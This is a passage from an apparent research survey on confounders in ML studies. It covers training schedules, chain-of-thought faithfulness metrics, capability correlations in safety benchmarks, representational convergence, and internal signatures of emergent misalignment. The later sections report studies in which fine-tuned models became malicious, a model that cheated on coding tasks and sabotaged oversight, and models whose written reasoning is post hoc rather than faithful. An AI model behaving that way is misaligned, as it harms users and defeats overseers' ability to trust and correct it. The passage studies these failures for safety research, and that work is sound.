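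*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation, that the 2020 result came from extrapolating from early training instead of using completed runs. In the final setup of Porian and colleagues, however, losses from partway through runs at a constant learning rate gave the lower exponent.

Calling something a confounder is a causal claim, so it needs a test. Besides showing that the schedule differed between two studies and that schedules affect the loss, researchers have to correct the schedule and check whether the disputed relation changes. Porian and colleagues did this for decay and found that the exponent hardly changed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did it for quantization, where the relation between data and damage weakened at one model size and disappeared at the other.

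### Comparing checkpoints before and after decay

Researchers who compare checkpoints should record each one's learning rate and the number of tokens it was trained on. Checkpoints from the constant phase of a WSD run all have the same learning rate, so they are suitable for studying the effect of further training. A trend that includes both these checkpoints and the finished model mixes the effect of more data with the effect of learning-rate decay.

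To compare finished models at different amounts of data, researchers can start a separate decay from several checkpoints in the constant phase. They should give every decay the same number of tokens, or repeat the comparison with a second decay length. Reporting how the result changes with the peak learning rate also helps, since it affected quantization damage more than training length did in some of the runs by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues.

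If a property jumps when the learning-rate decay begins, the best control is a second branch that continues from the same checkpoint at the constant rate, using the same tokens in the same order. A jump in only the decayed branch would be an effect of the decay, while a jump in both would suggest that the data caused it. This control is especially important when developers introduce new data at the start of the decay, as they did with OLMo 2.

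Correlating changes instead of levels doesn't solve the problem, because the loss, curvature, gradient size and quantization damage all change sharply when the learning rate falls. Their changes will therefore correlate even if none of them affects the others. Researchers should check whether the correlation also holds while the learning rate is constant, or among finished models trained with the same schedule.

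Public checkpoints often come from a single cosine run, in which the learning rate falls steadily as the number of tokens rises. No statistical correction can reliably separate their effects within one such run. A second run with a different planned length would help by providing checkpoints with the same number of tokens but a different learning rate. Without one, researchers can report how a property changed over the run, but they should not attribute the change to the amount of data.

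## Faithful reasoning and safety scores across model sizes

Larger models usually do better on almost every test, so general ability can confound comparisons across model sizes. Researchers can't easily match a small model and a large one on ability, the way they can give two training runs the same learning-rate schedule. Ability can also distort the measure itself, as size can distort measures of how similar two models' representations are. If capable models get a high score almost automatically, the score partly measures ability. Both problems affect research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful and whether safety benchmarks measure safety.

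### The same-answer rate

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Safety researchers would like to read these steps to find out why a model gave an answer. That works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. The reasoning could instead be post hoc, a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

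In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. They ran a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests. The reasoning changed the final answer in less than 10% of cases on three tests of school science, but in more than 60% on a test of algebra problems.

To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning:

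U = (questions with the same answer both ways) / (all questions)

They treated a high U as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, the 175-billion-parameter model had a higher U than the 13-billion-parameter model. On six tests, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest U, so smaller models also looked less faithful. On addition problems, U rose with model size, and at each size it was higher for easier problems.

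Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. They suggested that a large model can often answer confidently without reasoning steps and so relies on them less. They acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how a model reached its answers.

### How accuracy raises the rate

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right without reasoning and 95 right with it. It makes at most five mistakes each way, so it must give the same correct answer both times on at least 90 questions. In general,

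U ≥ p₀ + p₁ − 1

where p₀ is the accuracy without reasoning and p₁ the accuracy with it.

Consider two models with these accuracies. The first determines its answer before writing a justification. The second computes the answer through its written steps, but can reach the same answer without them if it must answer immediately. Only the first model's reasoning is post hoc, yet both models have a U of at least 90%. Withholding the reasoning is a test-time intervention, and like the ablations of attention heads, it can fail to show that something is important when there is a backup for it.

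*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of public models. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, one of the largest tested, answered about 92% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, both with and without reasoning. Those accuracies alone mean that U had to be at least 84%, and it was 92%.

The smallest model, a fine-tuned Pythia with 70 million weights, had a U of 100% on the same test for a different reason. It chose the same letter for every question, so it got only 23% right, about as many as by guessing. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this model scored 100% without reasoning because the version used always listed the correct answer first. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the choices, its accuracy fell to 26%.

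To correct for this bias, they divided U by N, the share of questions on which a model, answering without reasoning both times, picks the same letter after the choices are reordered. A model that always picks the same letter has a U and an N of 1, so its normalised score is 1. If there are four choices, a model that always picks the same answer by its content will pick the same letter about a quarter of the time, so a U of 0.92 gives it a normalised score of about 3.7.

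Across models and tests, accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the original measure (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalised one (R² = 0.740). The first figure is low because both very weak and very capable models had a high U, and a straight line fits a V-shaped pattern badly. The second is high partly because of the normalisation, since N tends to fall as accuracy rises.

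Bentham and colleagues also tried a correction that avoids the division. They listed the choices in one order with reasoning and another without, and counted how often the model chose the same answer regardless of its position. The R² between this measure and accuracy was 0.862. Because the order and the reasoning change together, either could cause a changed answer.

The next table shows some of these results for the easy science test. The "expected" column is the rate that accuracy alone would produce if the two answers were independent and mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong choices:

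p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) / 3

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, expected | Same answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 91.6% | 91.1% | 84% | 89% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 81.6% | 79.0% | 66% | 75% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 74.7% | 71.0% | 56% | 67% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 25.4% | 26.4% | 25% | 25% |

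The formula has no term for reasoning, but it ranks the models correctly and accounts for most of the differences between them. The Llama models' values are higher than it predicts, as we would expect if models tend to get the easier questions right both times.

The replication had mixed results. Larger Llama 2 models looked less faithful on both the original and the normalised measure. The Pythia models showed a V-shaped pattern with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters rather than 13 billion, and normalising made it much shallower. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. Its results are also less reliable because three of its sizes have figures identical to two decimal places on the easy science test, which suggests an error.

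### Confounder, cause or part of the measure

U at least partly measures ability, because high accuracy forces U upwards by arithmetic. Ability may also cause unfaithful reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues suggested, if models stop using their written steps once they no longer need them. Ability would then mediate the effect of size on faithfulness, and correcting for accuracy would remove a real effect. Ability would be a confounder if it raised U and separately changed how faithful the reasoning was. U could then correlate with faithfulness across models without measuring it.

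The R² values can't distinguish these possibilities. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model must reason less faithfully, and they advise against using U as a measure of faithfulness. Their results undermine the measure but don't show that large models reason faithfully.

The more elaborate tests from 2023 may have a similar weakness. In one, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. Across the eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the model's sensitivity to these mistakes correlated at about −0.95 with its accuracy without reasoning. A model that can answer without reasoning may ignore its steps, but it may also read them, notice the mistake and correct it.

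Bentham and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. Researchers would find the weights that store the information in a reasoning step, disturb them, and check whether this harms the answer more than a random disturbance does. Another option would be to train a model to answer certain questions unaided and see whether its reasoning on them becomes less faithful. This would test whether greater ability causes less faithful reasoning, but it requires a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend mostly on accuracy.

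### Admitting the influence of a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses a measure that comes closer to this. A model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

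Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers on 498 questions with six types of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 40% to 90% and had almost no relation to size (R² = 0.07, using the logarithm of the number of weights active for each token). For example, two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56% and 81%. The size comparison covers only 11 models because one developer has not disclosed its model's size. With so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 (R² = 0.36) to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate effect of size is still possible.

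This does not directly contradict the 2023 finding, because Lanham and colleagues measured whether the answer depended on the reasoning, while Young measured whether the reasoning disclosed a known influence. A model could mention a hint in its reasoning even if that reasoning has no effect on its answer. The models Young tested were also trained specifically to reason at length, and they came from many developers, whose different training methods could hide an effect of size.

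Ability still correlates with Young's measure, but in the opposite direction. Models that were more accurate without hints more often acknowledged that hints had influenced their answers, with an R² of about 0.47. Greater ability could explain this, but so could newer training methods, since the newer model had the higher rate in both the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

The choice of judge also affects scores and rankings. Young used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint, and compared its judgments with those from a combination of keyword matching and three other models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh, with 68%, when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and first, with 99%, under the combined method.

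### Safety benchmarks and the capability score

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether benchmarks for many aspects of AI safety also track general ability. They calculated a capability score for each model in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
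2. They found the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variance.
3. They used those weights to add up each model's results.

They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, where a higher result always means a safer model. The table shows some of these correlations.

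| Benchmark | What a high result means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
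| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general ability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They recommend that people who design new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and aim to keep it low.

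In one case, they could show that ability is part of the measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often assess it with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model has accuracy a and always states the same confidence c, a simple form of the score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A slightly overconfident model, always 100% confident but right 95% of the time, gets a better score of 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at only 0.20.

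For most of the other benchmarks, Ren and colleagues had no such decomposition and relied on the correlation. The sign of that correlation needs care, as WMDP shows. WMDP tests knowledge and reverses the score, so its results correlate with ability about as strongly as QuALITY's do, but in the opposite direction.

### When a correlated gain is still real

A safety benchmark can correlate with capability even if it measures safety well. More knowledgeable models may make fewer false statements, in which case capability causes the improvement and users benefit. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties, but their argument is mainly about priorities, since safety research can add less where ordinary progress will solve the problem anyway.

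Safety work can also produce the correlation. A reader, shash42, raised this in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues that summarises the paper. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have had better safety methods. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could become positive without any change to the benchmark.

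In reply, adamk, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests. Ideally, adamk added, training methods should tie every safety property to capability. A high correlation could therefore indicate a poor benchmark or successful safety training.

Later studies suggest that general ability remains a strong common factor in capability tests, but its relation to safety scores is unstable. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79% of the variance in frontier models' benchmark results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models labeled correctly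 correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 across the same 20 models, so the choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of models.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on who developed them. Among models from the same developer, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.26 with resisting jailbreaks. These averages are rough because there were only a few models per developer, but they suggest that a correlation across all models can partly reflect differences between developers.

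Safety scores also don't all measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. Two of the three, strictness in refusing requests and truthfulness, had a correlation of 0.01. If two quantities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third quantity add up to at most 1, so strictness and truthfulness can't both have a correlation much above 0.7 with general ability.

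Researchers can test a safety method by applying it to one model and measuring both safety and capability before and after. This keeps the model's size, developer and original training the same. If the safety result improves while capability stays level, greater general ability can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easier way to raise the score.

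## Whether larger models' representations converge

Network size can inflate measures of similarity between models, much as accuracy inflates the rate at which they give the same answer. This problem affected a well-known claim that models become more alike as they become more capable.

A network turns each input into a list of activations, its representation of that input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one has learned only from images and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and under the hypothesis, models approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind them.

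Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model treated the same items as similar. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) closely reproduced the image-caption comparison and measured a correlation of 0.85 between performance and agreement.

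Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that, in an idealised world, certain learners end up measuring the similarity of two events a and b by

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that the events occur close together. This quantity is the same for images and text if every event has exactly one image and one description. Real data break this condition, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

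If models shared concepts, a direction that represents deception in a small model might have a counterpart in a larger one, so alignment researchers could transfer a monitoring tool instead of building a new one for each model.

### A global and a local measure

Activation number 50 in one network has no natural partner in another, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that uses every pair of inputs:

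CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each model has only one activation per input, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each input, researchers find the k closest other inputs in each model and calculate the share that the two lists have in common, then average over inputs. Two invented models with one activation each show how the measures differ:

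| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 |
| Car | 10 | 0 |
| Bus | 11 | 1 |
| Oak | 20 | 20 |
| Pine | 21 | 21 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the local score with k = 1 is 1. But the models arrange the three groups differently, and CKA is only 0.25.

Conversely, CKA can be high even when inputs have different nearest neighbours in the two models. Suppose one model places eight inputs at 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24, and another uses the same positions but swaps the inputs at 1 and 3 and those at 21 and 23. CKA is then 0.98, although no input keeps its nearest neighbour.

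Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to nearest neighbours with k = 10, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but a trend is less convincing when researchers choose the measure after another has failed to show it. The highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

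### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which a larger network can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to anything. The first is width, the number of activations in a layer. Take two unrelated models, each with d independent random activations per input, and n inputs:

1. The covariance between any two activations should be zero, but in a finite sample its square averages 1 / (n − 1).
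2. There are d² such pairs between the models, so the squared covariances add up to about d² / (n − 1). This is the numerator of CKA, apart from a scaling factor that cancels.
3. On the same scale, the denominator is about d + d² / (n − 1), which makes the chance level of CKA roughly d / (d + n).

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would have a CKA score of about 0.16 at a width of 192, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. In a very wide random representation, every input is about equally far from every other. Any two such representations therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances, which raises their CKA score. The effect is smaller in real models because their activations are correlated with one another. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 in this setup, at any width.

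The second problem is that the method favours deeper models. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 pairs and 3.2 for 1,000. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

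### The permutation test

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level separately for each pair of models:

1. They shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one. This keeps each model's width, depth and activations but destroys any relation between the models.
2. They recalculated the score for every pair of layers, using the same shuffle throughout, and kept the maximum, as in the original analysis.
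3. They repeated this several hundred times to obtain a null distribution, the range of scores that occur without any relation.
4. They took roughly the 95th percentile of this distribution as a threshold c and rescaled the real score s to (s − c) / (1 − c), or to zero if s was below c.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1. A wide model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a calibrated score of 0.20, and so does a narrower model with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, so the wide model's apparent advantage disappears. In tests on unrelated random data, raw CKA rose with width while the calibrated score stayed at zero.

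Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' performance ranking.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after rotating one representation onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
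| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened or eliminated the global trends but hardly changed the local ones. The 204 pairs include only 12 language models, too few for a correlation of 0.45 to be significant. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity increases with capability.

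Most pairs of models showed no similarity beyond chance on a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close inputs. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not necessarily on how far apart they are. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The main evidence from 2024 survived the critique because it relied on nearest neighbours.

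### How local the shared structure is

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, which can still span a broad category. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car.

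Agreement stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data also kept their agreement in larger collections, so the drop wasn't a general failure of the measure. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and text models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. The trend with language-model performance was also much weaker in a collection of a million items, and it levelled off for recent models.

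### The September 2026 reply

CKA is global and depends on distances, whereas mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are close, so comparing the two measures changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances.

Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree over n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of those links that two models' trees have in common. In the invented example, Model A's tree runs cat–dog–car–bus–oak–pine and Model B's runs car–bus–cat–dog–oak–pine. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

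After calibration, all 204 pairs of models again scored above chance. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between model size and agreement was 0.77 for the trees and 0.91 for nearest neighbours. These averages are rough because each family has only three to five models.

The researchers then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. This necessarily lowered agreement, but it also weakened the correlation between agreement and model size. The average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for nearest neighbours and from 0.65 to 0.13 for trees between the most lenient setting and the strictest. This evidence suggests that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

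*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the global half of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared. In the invented example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the local measure. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

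Shi and colleagues also questioned whether the global trend had really vanished. When a score is the maximum similarity across layers, calibration applies one threshold to all of them, and the layers with the highest chance similarity largely determine that threshold. Those may not be the layers that match best, so a larger model's calibrated score can fall because of layers that did not contribute to its original score. In the LLaMA-1 family, this calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only middle layers or only last layers, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. Global convergence is therefore still an open question. Researchers can avoid this calibration problem by choosing the layers before they look at the scores.

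### What a corrected trend leaves open

The permutation test compares a score with the score two models would get if they had no relation. Shuffling the captions destroys every relation, whatever produced it, so the test can rule out chance but not confounding.

Convergence might cause ability, if an accurate representation of the world helps a model with many tasks. The correlations with common sense and mathematics fit this idea, but general ability could confound them. The three reasons that Huh and colleagues give for convergence mostly suggest that ability causes convergence, since learning to do many tasks well pushes models towards a shared representation. Making two models more alike might then improve neither. Koepke and colleagues also cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match, so similar behaviour doesn't seem to require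 similar representations.

Shared training data could also produce the trend. Developers draw on much the same web pages and images, and larger models are usually trained on more of them, which could raise both performance and similarity. Training does affect measured similarity. The representations of CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were, and this similarity fell after further training to classify images. Longer and more detailed captions in the test also increased similarity, with no change to the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) therefore argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the similarity fully.

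Researchers could separate these explanations by training models of one size on datasets that overlap to different degrees. They could also add a regularizer that pulls a language model's similarities towards those of a vision model, and compare the result with that of the same regularizer applied to shuffled captions. If only the correct pairing improved the model's abilities, that would be evidence that convergence contributes to them.

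Two models can also have similar internal structures without representing the same things, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. The paper suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. A monitoring tool built for one model can work on another only with a correct map between their activations, and CKA doesn't test any particular map. Randomly rotating one model's activations can make the map wrong while leaving CKA unchanged.

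*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses interventions to test maps between models' representations. The researchers changed one model's activations, used the map to apply the corresponding change to a second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. In four setups with Pythia models, a purely descriptive criterion accepted 12 of 20 deliberately false maps. The intervention test rejected all the false maps and accepted the genuine one in every setup.

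## Internal warning signs of misalignment in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a narrow purpose, which can change its behaviour in ways they did not intend. Several groups have found directions along which a model's activations shift when fine-tuning makes the model malicious. Developers could use such a direction to predict misbehaviour, explain it, or train against it, but each use needs different evidence.

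### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in which it praised dictators or recommended crimes, for example. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

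The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 preregistered ones.

The effect also occurs outside code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, as did the reasoning model o3-mini when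 reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers.

### Prediction, control and mediation

Suppose fine-tuned models that misbehave have also moved along some direction v in their activations. Researchers might then make any of three claims:

- **Prediction:** models that have moved further along v show more of the trait.
- **Control:** moving a model along v changes how much of the trait it shows.
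- **Mediation:** fine-tuning produced the trait by moving the model along v.

Showing that an internal change predicts misalignment requires only a correlation that holds in new models. Showing that the change controls misalignment requires intervening on it at test time, and showing that it mediates the effect of fine-tuning requires preventing it during training while the model still learns everything else from the data.

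A simple linear model shows why control does not imply mediation. Let fine-tuning move the model a units along v, let each unit add b percentage points to the rate of misaligned answers, and let fine-tuning add another c points by other routes. The total effect is

T = ab + c

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's activations by an amount a along a direction v, and each unit of that movement adds b points to the model's misalignment score. Monitoring measures a, and steering estimates b. If a is 2, b is 3 and the score rises by 24 points, then movement along v accounts for only 6 of those points, and other changes account for the remaining 18. Movement along v could still predict misalignment perfectly across models, because stronger fine-tuning could increase a and the effect of the other changes in proportion.

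Steering the model back along v can be just as misleading, because it can cancel changes that movement along v didn't cause. Moving the model back by eight units would remove all 24 points, although 18 of them had other causes.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describe the procedure:

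1. Prompt the model to show the trait, and separately to suppress it.
2. Record the activations in both conditions and average each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector, v = h̄_show − h̄_suppress.

Researchers steer the model by replacing its activations h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. To monitor fine-tuning, they can compare average activations on the same prompts before and after:

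m = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / ‖v‖

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that, across fine-tuned models, movement along the vector correlated strongly with both intended and unintended changes in the corresponding trait. Projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning also identified datasets, and even individual examples, that would induce the trait.

These results support using shifts along the vector to predict behavior. The training data is the obvious confounder, since a worse dataset could push the model further along the vector and separately make it behave worse. Monitoring also depends on the vector keeping its meaning as the weights change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, does not establish whether its map of persona vectors remains accurate after fine-tuning.

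The evidence that persona vectors control behavior is stronger. Adding a persona vector induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested such vectors at five checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 against two control vectors of the same length, a random direction and a vector derived from the same data with shuffled labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls. At one setting, the sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by 42.5 points, while the controls usually lowered it. In Xun's study, by contrast, a probe could read the directions, but they rarely steered the model.

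"Where is the Mind?" goes further and calls persona vectors the mechanistic basis of emergent misalignment, citing the steering results. This implies that fine-tuning produces misalignment through those vectors, which steering a finished model can't establish.

Chen and colleagues also tested preventative steering, in which they added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The resulting model acquired less of the trait. The idea is that the vector already supplies the shift that would fit the training data, so training needs to change the weights less.

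Preventative steering adds a vector v during training, but it does not cleanly test whether fine-tuning produces a trait through v. If adding v makes the model malicious, the model already fits malicious training data fairly well, so training pushes it less toward malice along any direction, not only v. The method could therefore work even if ordinary fine-tuning produced the trait mainly through other directions.

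### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Persona vectors require researchers to choose a trait in advance. Wang and colleagues instead searched for whatever had changed, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

Each dₖ is a direction, called a feature, and zₖ is how active it is. Most of the zₖ are zero for any given input. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, which the autoencoder learned from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. Wang and colleagues narrowed them down in steps:

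1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten features and checked whether misalignment fell.
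4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original model misaligned, and steering away suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that the feature controls misalignment.

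The change in the toxic persona feature also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. This is partly due to selection, because the researchers had ranked features by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice were not among the nine, so they are a fairer test. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks is an even better test. It scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests, and the feature was more active in it.

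Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. They suggest using the feature's activity as an early warning.

However, each mixture was a separate training run, so the experiment didn't show that the feature rises before misalignment within one run. An alarm set at the 5% level would have flagged models that passed the misalignment test. Those models might have misbehaved in rare cases that the test missed, or the feature might simply respond to bad training data. Testing the flagged models further could distinguish early warnings from false alarms.

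*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later found similar changes in other models. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers in 17 to 35% of cases. Features related to jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became more active in all of them, while features related to refusal and empathy became less active. But most of the features that changed strongly had no apparent connection to alignment and related to aspects such as conversation structure. So a large change during fine-tuning is weak evidence that a feature contributes to misalignment, and researchers need steering to find the features that do.

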